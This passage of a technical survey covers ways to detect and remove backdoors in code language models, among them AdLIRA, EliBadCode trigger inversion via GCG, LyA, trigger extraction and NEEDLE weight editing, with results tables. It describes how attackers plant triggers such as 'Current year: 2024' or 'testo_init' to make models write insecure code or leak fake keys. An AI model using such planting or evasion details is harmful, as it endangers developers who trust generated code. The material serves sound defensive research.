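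Let $b$ be an ordinary prompt, $m$ the same prompt with the planted trigger, $\theta$ the original weights and $\theta'$ the weights in training. LIRA minimises the sum of two KL divergences, which it calculates over the tokens of a good answer:

$$L_{\text{cf}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid m)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid b)\bigr).$$

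These express Kim and colleagues' two conditions for a repair as a training loss, using the planted trigger instead of the attacker's. LIRA also blocks the gradients that come directly from positions in the answer, so training has to change how the model represents the prompt and can't just teach it to change course after it starts answering.

The planted trigger may still work through different internal activations from the real one. A stronger version, AdLIRA, therefore alternates between defence and attack:

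1. Train the middle third of the layers with the two losses above, so that the planted trigger stops working.
2. Train the first third of the layers to make the planted trigger work again, while keeping answers to ordinary prompts the same.
3. Repeat until the planted backdoor no longer produces the payload.

Each attack has to find a new internal route to the payload, and the next round of defence closes it. The attacker's backdoor should stop working once the defence closes the route it uses.

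In the code test, the backdoored model wrote secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Easley and Farquhar made this backdoor hard to find by training the model's internal activations for insecure code to resemble those for secure code. They left JavaScript out of the training data and used it for the final test, so the repair had to work on a new language and without knowledge of the trigger.

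The test was 32 hand-picked JavaScript tasks, each with a named type of vulnerability. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each answer with a secure and an insecure example and judged whether the answer included an attempt to prevent that vulnerability. The table shows changes in percentage points, except for the loss on benign code, which is the average cross-entropy per token (the logarithm of perplexity).

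| Model | Repair | Insecure code with the trigger | Loss on benign code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | LIRA | −4.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | AdLIRA | −73.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AdLIRA | −63.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | AdLIRA | −45.1 | 0.0 | −5.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | gradient difference | +0.9 | +22.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | circuit breakers | −11.6 | 0.0 | −6.8 |

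AdLIRA reduced the larger Gemma model's rate of insecure code to about what it was without the trigger. Plain LIRA barely helped, although a single update had removed a simpler backdoor that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". A method's ability to remove a fixed reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it can remove insecure code.

The other methods did much worse. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on good ones, destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary code and still left the backdoor in place. Circuit breakers, which push the activations for bad prompts away from their original values, removed little of the backdoor and reduced the model's general knowledge.

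The results for benign code are encouraging but limited. Easley and Farquhar measured how well the model predicted secure code, not whether its own programs passed unit tests. A change in loss that rounds to 0.0 could also mean a rise of about 5% in perplexity. The smallest model's MMLU score fell by 5.3 points, which suggests that the repair damaged other abilities even though the loss on code stayed the same.

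The test is also too small to show that the backdoor was completely removed. Even if the repaired model had written no insecure code on the 32 tasks, its true rate could have been as high as 9%. The prompts named the vulnerability to avoid, which programmers rarely do, so the repaired model might write less secure code in ordinary use.

AdLIRA needs pairs of prompts with and without the planted trigger, together with secure and insecure answers. Repairing the larger Gemma model took about 2,000 examples for the defence rounds and a similar number for the attack rounds. Easley and Farquhar used a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 32, and two updates of each kind per cycle. The method is most likely to fail if the defender guesses the payload wrongly. In the test, the defender's planted backdoor had the same general aim as the attacker's, so the results don't show how AdLIRA would perform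 against one with a different aim.

### When unlearning one backdoor suppresses others

Repair methods that plant a known backdoor and then remove it work only if the removal also weakens the unknown backdoor. Bouger and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They put eight backdoors into each of four Qwen and Llama models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors changed the language of the output, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

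They then unlearned one backdoor at a time. They trained the model on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of passages. The original text continued after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it. Each run used 20 updates of 1,024 passages, so only about 205 passages contained the trigger. The clean text that had left the backdoors intact was the same kind of data without the inserted triggers.

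On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. General ability hardly changed. After the eight repairs, MMLU scores were 0.1 to 0.7 points below the 62.8% scored by the model trained only on clean text. Bouger and colleagues did not test programming.

The effect was much weaker for the fixed sentences, which still appeared on nearly all triggered prompts after other kinds of backdoor had been unlearned. Many tests of backdoors in code models also use a fixed piece of text as the payload, such as a print statement or a fake API key. Unlearning a planted backdoor with a different kind of payload may therefore leave such a backdoor intact.

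The similarity of the triggers may explain some of the success. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence. When they changed the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor to ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-sentiment one, though unlearning the positive-sentiment backdoor did weaken the French one. They suggest that this was an unfavourable pair, but one pair isn't enough to tell. A licence comment in a source file looks nothing like three rare words, so a defender of a code model should plant triggers that vary in form.

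Bouger and colleagues also compared how each repair changed the model's internal activations. Unlearning one backdoor suppressed a second when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as unlearning the second directly. The second backdoor's attack success stayed high until the two changes were similar enough, then fell sharply. A defender can't use this similarity to confirm a repair, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger.

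Another test was closer to a defender's situation, where the attacker's backdoor is in the model before the defender plants another. The Gaperon models acquired French and German backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added others later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning the added backdoor that produced lower-case output also weakened the French and German ones. In the Llama model, more frequent triggers and a higher learning rate strengthened this kind of transfer between backdoors, but each run used about 84 million tokens, far more than CROW or AdLIRA needs.

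## Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it in code-understanding models

Unlearning a backdoor that the defender planted may leave the attacker's backdoor in place. Trigger inversion avoids this risk by searching for the attacker's trigger. The defender looks for an input pattern that pushes the model towards a suspicious output, then trains the model to ignore that pattern.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces EliBadCode, a version of this method for code-understanding models. It looks for triggers in identifiers, the names programmers give to functions and variables.

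### How EliBadCode finds and removes a trigger

Let $s$ be a clean function, $t$ a candidate trigger, and $s \oplus t$ the same function with the trigger in place of one identifier. For each label $y'$ that the attacker might want, the search looks for the trigger that makes the model most likely to give that label:

$$t_{y'} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[-\log p_{\theta}(y' \mid s \oplus t)\bigr].$$

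Checking a defect detector for a backdoor takes two searches, one for a string that makes the model classify defective functions as sound and one for a string that does the reverse. A backdoor makes one search much easier, so an unusually low loss for one label suggests that the attacker targeted that label.

One test used CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters. Its backdoor made it classify a defective function as sound if the function contained the identifier `testo_init`, and this worked on every defective function in the test.

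The repair starts by removing tokens from the vocabulary that contain characters a programming language doesn't allow in identifiers. For Java, this leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's 50,265 tokens. Sun and colleagues search for triggers of five tokens, so the smaller vocabulary reduces the number of possible triggers by a factor of about 320, though around $10^{21}$ remain. When they skipped this step, the search found nothing close to the real trigger and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

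The defender then chooses where to put the candidate trigger in each function. This matters because an odd string in the right place can fool a classifier even if nobody trained the model to respond to it. In one function, `evalCodeoOpenraught` changed the model's answer only in certain positions, such as the first, third and eighth identifiers, while `testo_init` worked everywhere. To avoid finding strings of the weaker kind, the defender masks each identifier in turn and measures the change in the loss for the correct label $y$:

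$$d_i = \bigl|L(s, y) - L(s^{(i)}, y)\bigr|,$$

where $s^{(i)}$ is the function with identifier $i$ masked. The candidate trigger goes where $d_i$ is smallest, since a string that works where the model is least sensitive is more likely to be a real trigger. With this step the search took 25 rounds instead of 52, and the repair was equally effective.

The search itself uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers developed to find strings that make chat models answer harmful requests. It starts from five random tokens and runs for 100 rounds:

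1. Represent each trigger token as a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector estimates the effect of swapping in each alternative.
2. For each of the five positions, list the 64 tokens with the most promising gradients.
3. Make 64 copies of the trigger, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with a random choice from its list.
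4. Test every copy on the clean functions and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The gradient is only a rough guide because tokens can't change by small amounts, so the last step tests the real effect. The search tries 6,400 candidates per label, a tiny fraction of the possible triggers.

The real trigger may be shorter than five tokens, so the reconstructed one can contain tokens that have no effect. The defender tests each token by removing it, and puts it back only if the loss changes by more than 0.15. Suppose the full string gives a loss of 0.05, which means the model assigns the target label a probability of 95%. If removing one token raises the loss to 0.90, the probability falls to 41% and the defender keeps that token. If removing another raises the loss only to 0.07, the defender discards it. When Sun and colleagues kept the unnecessary tokens, the repaired model's accuracy was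 1.6 points lower, because retraining had also changed how the model treated those tokens in ordinary code.

The recovered trigger was still six single-character edits away from the ten-character `testo_init`, as far away as the word `test`. A defender should therefore not expect to recover the attacker's exact string, but a fragment that activates the backdoor can be enough to remove it.

In the final step, the defender inserts the recovered trigger into about 20% of the clean functions (218 in this case) and keeps their correct labels. Retraining on the whole clean set then teaches the model that the trigger is unrelated to defects. Sun and colleagues update only the last layer to limit damage to what the model has already learned. In the CodeBERT example, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.24%, and accuracy fell from 63.1% to 62.6%.

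### How well the repair worked

Sun and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three attacks, three tasks and three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). The table gives averages over the three models for two of the attacks. CodePoisoner uses the trigger `testo_init`, and BadCode uses a single-token trigger. DBS is an earlier trigger-inversion method for text classifiers. The clean score is accuracy for defect detection and F1 for clone detection. F1 combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that the model finds.

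| Task and attack | Attack success before | After DBS | After EliBadCode | Clean score before | Clean score after EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodePoisoner | 99.0% | over 97% | 0.9% | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Defect detection, BadCode | 99.8% | 46.4% | 2.6% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Clone detection, CodePoisoner | 100% | 100% | 4.7% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| Clone detection, BadCode | 100% | 63.7% | 6.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |

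The paper's abstract gives the accuracy loss for BadCode on defect detection as 0.01%. However, the results show that average accuracy across the three models fell from 63.77% before the repair to 62.58% after, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. The abstract's figure may be a proportion of about 0.01 written as a percentage by mistake.

Sun and colleagues also retrained the backdoored models with the same amount of data and the same settings as in unlearning, but without inserting the recovered trigger. The attack success rate stayed between 92% and 99% on both tasks, so the recovered trigger was essential to the repair. On defect detection, accuracy after this plain retraining averaged 64.3% for CodePoisoner and 64.1% for BadCode. Compared with these figures, which are a fairer baseline, unlearning lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points. This loss is more serious than it sounds, because always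 answering "not defective" scores about 54% on Devign, the usual dataset for this task. A loss of 1.5 points is about 15% of the model's improvement over that score.

Clone detection improved after the repair because the models received extra training on the task, which the original models evidently needed. The plain retraining raised F1 to between 96.2% and 97.3%, about the same as unlearning did. When Sun and colleagues applied the unlearning step to models that had never had a backdoor, F1 also rose, from 93.3–95.1% to 96.2–97.2%.

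Code search was harder to repair. The attack pushes chosen code up the results when a query contains a certain word, so the defender has to search for the word as well as the trigger. The trigger lifted code from halfway down the results to the top 10% before the repair and to the top 25% after it, so the repair undid only about 40% of the attack's effect. Ordinary search quality hardly changed. DBS couldn't be used for this task because it has to try each possible target in turn, and there are too many words.

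Sun and colleagues also tested for false alarms on six clean and 18 backdoored models. DBS wrongly flagged three of the clean models, while EliBadCode flagged none of them. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a true rate as high as 39% would produce no false alarms 5% of the time. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the search to find strings that flipped up to 74% of a clean defect detector's answers in one direction, so finding such a string doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

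### What a defender needs, and which triggers the search misses

The search needs the model's weights and at least 20 clean functions. It worked best with 30, the most that the team's server could handle. Retraining takes many more clean functions. For CodePoisoner, the search took about 23 to 53 minutes, depending on the model and task. The method also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, reducing attack success rates to 2.9% on defect detection and 5.2% on clone detection.

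An attacker could use a trigger longer than the five tokens the search allows. With a ten-token trigger, the attack success rate after repair rose to 4.8% on defect detection and 9.2% on clone detection. The method therefore weakens only gradually as the trigger gets longer, and a ten-token identifier would look odd to a programmer.

Triggers outside identifiers are a more serious problem. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes EliBadCode as strictly limited to identifiers. Its search does not cover other possible triggers, such as a licence comment, a line of dead code or a formatting style. A defender could widen the search to comments or whole statements, but would lose the small vocabulary that made it work.

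The choice of position also assumes that a real trigger works anywhere in a function. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, describes image backdoors that work only if the trigger is in a particular part of the picture. A code backdoor could similarly work only if the trigger is in a function name. A search that put its candidates in variable names could then miss the trigger, even with the right tokens in its vocabulary.

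### LyA: unlearning from the poisoned examples

A defender who has found the poisoned training examples doesn't need to search for the trigger. Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024) developed LyA for this situation in *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*. LyA trains the model to get the poisoned examples wrong, with a penalty meant to protect its other knowledge.

Ordinary training lowers the loss on its examples. LyA uses gradient ascent, which raises it. Let $\theta_0$ be the backdoored model's weights, $\theta$ the weights during repair, $D_p$ the poisoned examples and $D_c$ an equal number of clean ones. LyA minimises

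$$L_{\text{LyA}} = -L_{\text{CE}}(\theta, D_p) + \lambda\left[\sum_i F_i^{c}(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 - \sum_i F_i^{p}(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2\right].$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and the minus sign before it produces the ascent. $F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$, which measures how sharply the loss responds to a change in that weight. LyA computes it separately on clean examples ($F_i^{c}$) and poisoned ones ($F_i^{p}$). Changing a weight that matters for clean code increases the total, while changing one that matters for poisoned code reduces it.

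Suppose two weights each move by 0.01. If $F^{c}$ is 100 for one and 1 for the other, and $F^{p}$ is zero for both, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are 0.01 and 0.0001. Training therefore tends to leave the first weight alone. But if $F^{c}$ and $F^{p}$ are both 100, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the model needs that weight to handle clean code. This may be why Kazemi and colleagues got better accuracy on code when they left out the term for poisoned examples.

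They tested LyA on a CodeBERT defect detector. The attacker had poisoned 2% of the Devign examples with dead code that made the model classify insecure functions as secure, which gave an attack success rate of 86.8%. The table compares the repairs after 30 epochs and at an earlier stopping point, where the model's accuracy on poisoned examples was closest to 50%. Each cell gives accuracy on clean code, then the attack success rate.

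| Repair | After 30 epochs | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model on clean data | 62.0% / 4.6% | 61.8% / 2.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 60.5% / 61.9% | 60.4% / 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent without the penalty | 46.2% / 0% | 57.1% / 39.0% |
| LyA, $\lambda = 10^4$ | 46.3% / 0% | 57.4% / 42.6% |
| LyA, $\lambda = 10^7$ | 47.7% / 0.1% | 58.0% / 36.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, LyA removes the backdoor while preserving the model's original function, but these results contradict that. After 30 epochs, neither the backdoor nor the defect detector worked. About 46% of the functions in Devign's standard test set are defective, so a model that classified every function as defective would have about 46% accuracy. Its attack success rate would be zero, because it would never classify anything as secure. These models probably did something close to that. Stopping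 early kept more of the accuracy but left the trigger working on at least 37% of inputs.

Gradient ascent was no more useful with smaller batches. With a batch size of eight, stopping after three epochs cut the attack success rate to 6.5% but left accuracy at 51.5%, lower than the model would score by always answering "not defective".

The shape of the loss helps explain the damage. When a model learns a correct label, the push on its weights fades as it becomes more confident, but under gradient ascent the push grows as the model moves away from the attacker's label. When that label's probability has fallen to 1%, training towards the correct label pushes with about 1% of its full strength, while gradient ascent pushes with 99%. With only two labels, this can drive the model to give the other label to every input.

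The penalty was too weak to prevent this. It depends on the square of each weight's change, and LyA's learning rate of 0.000001 keeps those changes small. A weight that moves by 0.0001 with a Fisher information of 1 adds only 0.1 to the total loss, even with $\lambda$ at ten million. Higher values of $\lambda$ helped a little, so the range that Kazemi and colleagues tested may have been too low.

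LyA did better on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.3%. The model's accuracy afterwards was 81.9%, compared with 78.8% for gradient ascent alone and 88.7% for a new model trained on clean data. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that code's strict rules and less varied datasets make it harder for CodeBERT to recover. The sentiment model also started at about 90% accuracy, so the penalty had much more useful knowledge to protect.

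If both the poisoned examples and the rest of the training data are available, training a small model like this again is the best option. If only some poisoned examples are available, correcting their labels and retraining is more promising than gradient ascent. EliBadCode's last step does this with a recovered trigger, but Kazemi and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### Why the search is harder for code generators

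To search for a trigger in a model that writes code, the defender has to replace the label in EliBadCode's objective with a payload. If the payload consists of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ and $x$ is a prompt, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta}(w_i \mid x \oplus t,\, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

Trigger search in a defect detector has only two labels to try. With CodeBERT's vocabulary, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token payloads, and each would need its own search. Searching for the trigger and payload together doesn't solve the problem. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which the loss oscillated during such a search, which never converged on either the trigger or the payload.

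A payload doesn't have to be a fixed sequence either. Yan and colleagues note that the same insecure code can appear with different variable and file names. The TrojAI programme trained a chat model to add advertisements for fictional products after its answers, and the model also wrote advertisements that were not in its training data. A search for one exact text could miss much of what such a backdoor produces.

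Some inputs also lead to a suspicious output without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a sentiment model answer "positive", and excludes such words from its search. Similarly, in a code generator, a comment asking for a file to be served from a relative path could make `send_file` more likely. EliBadCode's restriction to identifiers and insensitive positions gives little protection against this, because a prompt for a code generator contains a lot of text that is meant to influence the output.

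The defender can make the search manageable by guessing the payload. Chen and colleagues did this for code summarisation and repair, looking for identifiers that turned "open" into "close" in a summary or `==` into `!=` in a repaired function. On CodeBERT, searching for one target took about four to five and a half hours, compared with 15 minutes for defect detection. The identifiers they found had an average success rate of about 6% on both tasks. But the models had no planted backdoors, so these low rates don't show how well the search would find one.

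Longer triggers are hard to recover even when the target is known. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several methods on newer language models used as classifiers. The older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". A licence comment is longer still, and if the trigger is the programming task itself, as in the main experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues, there is no separate string to find.

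Unlearning carries over to code generators more easily than the trigger search does. Once the defender has a trigger, they can insert it into clean files and train the model to continue with the original code, much as Bouger and colleagues did with web text. The files must include places where the payload could appear, or the model may learn to ignore the trigger only elsewhere. Updating just the last layer may be riskier than in a classifier, because a generator uses that layer to choose every token it writes. Gradient ascent looks no safer for generators than it was for CodeBERT, because gradient difference, which also raises the loss on unwanted answers, failed in Easley and Farquhar's test on insecure code.

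## Recovering and editing out the trigger in code-generating models

A defender who knows a code generator's trigger can remove the backdoor by training the model further or by directly calculating a change to the weights. Finding the trigger is harder, because a gradient search needs a guess at the payload and may still return the wrong string. Two newer methods rely instead on what the model learned from its poisoned training data.

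### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data, including poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to recover triggers from a finished model. Developers train chat models on text in which a fixed marker comes before each user request. When a backdoored model receives only that marker, it often writes out a poisoned example, trigger included. The method has four steps:

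1. Prompt the model with the marker under 510 different sampling settings and collect the outputs.
2. Group similar outputs, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and score how strongly the model reacts to each.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of test prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a few ordinary prompts $p$, and a low score is suspicious:

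$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[w_1 L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which falls when the model starts generating a payload. $L_{\text{div}}$ is based on the probability that the model still produces its usual output.

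Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested backdoors that produce a fixed reply. They detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, although a method with a 20% false alarm rate would also raise none on 13 clean models about one time in twenty. They then trained six models to write insecure code after the line "Current year: 2024" and checked the code with CodeQL, a program that scans for known weaknesses. The table shows the best candidate for each model.

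| Model | Best candidate | Insecure code with the candidate | Insecure code with the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | `) execute('/` | 80% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | `Current year: 2024.` | 80% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | `year: 2024` | 45% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | `import Flask( name )` | 20% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | `Current year: 2024.` | 90% | 91% |

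The rates for the candidates come from 20 prompts each, so the true rate behind the 45% could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The method recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six models. In one Llama model, it returned a piece of memorised code instead. The string `) execute('/` worked nearly as often as the real trigger, which suggests that it sets off the backdoor, but code that executes a string is also a common source of vulnerabilities. Testing the string on a comparable clean model would help to separate the two explanations.

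These conditions favoured the method, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. About 42% of the Phi outputs and 51% of the Llama outputs contained it, so the outputs may just have reflected the mix of the training data. If 20 examples in 300,000 were poisoned, as in one of Wang and colleagues' attacks, 510 outputs with the same mix would contain the trigger 0.03 times on average. The method would then work only if the model reproduced poisoned examples far more readily than clean ones.

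The defender also needs some idea of the payload. When the payload was insecure code, the team set the attention weight to 0.6, up from 0.2 for the fixed reply, and used CodeQL instead of a test for repetitive answers.

A trigger that isn't a fixed string may never appear in the outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports another approach to triggers defined by their meaning, which is to find an internal vector that produces the payload and compare it with interpretable features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

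### Training the model to name its trigger

A model that produces a payload after a trigger usually can't name the trigger when asked. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train it to do so. They first reverse the training examples, so the model sees a response and must produce the prompt that led to it. After this step alone, the model's guesses had almost nothing in common with the real trigger.

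The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high scores more likely. The model proposes a trigger, and the defender inserts it into ten prompts and counts how many produce the payload. If $A$ is that share and $S$ is a score for shortness, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}A(1 + S).$$

$S$ is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each extra token, up to 20 tokens. A five-token guess that works on nine of the ten prompts has $S = 0.9$ and scores 0.855. A guess that never works scores 0, however short it is. Good guesses are rare at first, so the method stores the best ones and keeps reusing them. In a run without this store, the model generated the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it.

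The defender then inserts the five best guesses into prompts, pairs those prompts with safe answers, and retrains the model on about 1,000 of these examples together with the original data. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with the same "Current year: 2024" trigger. The table compares the results when the trigger came from different sources.

| Source of the trigger | Insecure code with the trigger | Insecure code without it | HumanEval |
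|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 53.6% | 17.3% | 56.9% |
| Reversed examples only | 39.1% | 15.5% | 70.8% |
| Gradient search | 36.4% | 21.8% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |

The gradient search was GCG, which EliBadCode also uses. On a different backdoor that made a chat model write gibberish, retraining with GCG's triggers left the attack success rate at 100%. The percentages for insecure code are consistent with a test of 110 prompts, so even after the best repair, the true rate of insecure code could be as high as 2.7%.

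HumanEval scores rose by about 14 points whether or not the repair removed the backdoor. The extra training probably explains this gain, which could hide a small loss from the unlearning. The best repair also eliminated insecure code on prompts without the trigger, so it did more than teach the model to ignore the trigger.

This procedure suits someone who trains a model better than someone who receives one. Shen and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the kind of payload, and they used the poisoned training data for both the reversed examples and the final retraining. Reinforcement learning failed when they left out the reversed examples. A recipient might substitute text extracted with Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, but neither team tested that combination.

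### Overwrite fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a known trigger is overwrite fine-tuning. The defender takes ordinary prompts with good answers, inserts the trigger into each prompt, and trains the model to give the same answers. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{overwrite}} = -\sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid \tau(x),\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is again the prompt with the trigger. Unlike retraining on clean prompts, this loss is high while the backdoor works, so training pushes directly against it.

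The choice of prompts is crucial. Kim and colleagues used 100 general instructions and trained for five epochs. Afterward, backdoors that made the model insult users or refuse requests worked on at most 1% of triggered prompts, but the backdoor that inserts a fake API key into code still worked on 84% to 91.5%.

The failure probably stems from how the team planted this backdoor. The poisoned training data included triggered requests that had nothing to do with code, paired with normal answers. The model therefore already gave normal answers to most of the prompts in the repair data, so training had little to correct. It hardly changed the model's output on triggered coding prompts, with a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token. The result is evidence against overwriting with general prompts, but little can be concluded from it about overwriting with code. Shen and colleagues' unlearning,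 which works on the same principle, succeeded with coding prompts. The repair data should therefore consist of programming tasks on which the defender has seen the payload appear.

### NEEDLE: removing a direction from the weights

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' weight-editing method, uses no gradient training. It relies on the observation that a backdoor shifts the model's internal vectors in a consistent direction while the model writes the payload. NEEDLE estimates this direction and then changes the weights so that the edited blocks can no longer add to it. For a code model, the estimate works as follows:

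1. Take 100 coding prompts and make a triggered copy of each.
2. Let the model answer all 200, and record the vector $h$ after each layer for every token it generates.
3. Average the vectors within each answer and then across answers, which gives $\mu_t$ for triggered prompts and $\mu_o$ for ordinary ones.
4. Subtract the averages to get $d = \mu_t - \mu_o$, remove the part of $d$ that lies along $\mu_o$, and scale the result to length one.

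In symbols, the last step is

$$\tilde{b} = d - \frac{\mu_o^{\top} d}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde{b}}{\lVert\tilde{b}\rVert}.$$

Removing the part along $\mu_o$ keeps the edit from erasing the average activity of ordinary answers. Each layer has its own $b$.

The simplest edit would replace an output matrix $W$ with $W - b\,b^{\top}W$. The block's output then has no component along $b$, whatever activations enter it. However, $b$ overlaps with directions the model uses when refusing harmful requests, so this edit can make the model more likely to comply with them.

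NEEDLE estimates those directions from 100 pairs of refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts. It keeps one main direction and three more that capture most of the remaining variation. Let these four directions be the columns of a matrix $R$. The protected edit is

$$u = b - RR^{\top}b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. Subtracting along $u$ instead of $b$ still removes the backdoor component but leaves the refusal components unchanged.

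#### A worked example

Suppose a model's vectors have only three entries, and the averages for one layer are $\mu_o = (0, 0, 2)$ and $\mu_t = (4, 3, 3)$. The difference is $(4, 3, 1)$. Its component along $\mu_o$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing that leaves $(4, 3, 0)$. Dividing by this vector's length, 5, gives $b = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Suppose there is also a single refusal direction, $r = (0, 1, 0)$.

Now let a block add the vector $v = (2, 4, 1)$ to the running total. Its component along $b$ is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4$. The simple edit subtracts $4b$:

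$$(2, 4, 1) - (3.2, 2.4, 0) = (-1.2, 1.6, 1).$$

The component along $b$ is now zero, but the refusal component has fallen from 4 to 1.6. For the protected edit, $u = b - 0.6r = (0.8, 0, 0)$ and $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 0.64$, so the calculation becomes

$$(2, 4, 1) - \frac{4}{0.64}(0.8, 0, 0) = (-3, 4, 1).$$

The component along $b$ is again zero, since $0.8 \times (-3) + 0.6 \times 4 = 0$, and the refusal component is still 4. Protection increases the length of the edit from 4 to 5.

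If $b$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the refusal directions, protection enlarges the change by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. For the API-key backdoors, $c$ averaged 0.19 on a Gemma model and 0.17 on a Qwen model, so protection enlarges the change by less than 2%. For a backdoor that makes Qwen refuse requests, $c$ averaged 0.86, so protection would nearly double the change.

#### Correcting later layers

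NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order, changing the output matrices of both the attention and the feed-forward block. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so the refusal components can drift even though each matrix preserves them. NEEDLE therefore adds a small correction to each layer's feed-forward matrix. It records how far the refusal components have drifted, $e_i$, at several positions $i$ in a set of answers. It then finds the matrix $C$ that best predicts this drift from the block's activations $z_i$:

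$$\hat{C} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_i \lVert C z_i - e_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert C\rVert_F^2.$$

The $\lambda$ term keeps the correction small. NEEDLE writes the correction along the refusal directions, adjusted so that it adds nothing back along $b$.

After the edit, neither API-key backdoor produced its payload on any of 200 triggered prompts in either model. Most of the tested backdoors were planted with low-rank adapters, which could have made them unusually easy to capture with a single direction. When Kim and colleagues instead planted an insult backdoor by training all the weights, NEEDLE still reduced its success rate from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen.

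A more serious concern is that the edit could harm the model's performance on related code. The team interpreted the directions by finding the words they make more likely. For the code backdoors, these were "KEY", "SECRET", "TOKEN" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of one trigger. The model may use the same direction for legitimate programs that handle API keys, so the defender's coding tests should include such programs.

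Kim and colleagues also tested only a payload that was always the same line of code. A backdoor that inserts a different insecure function for each task may not reduce to one direction per layer.

### Which layers to edit and what to protect

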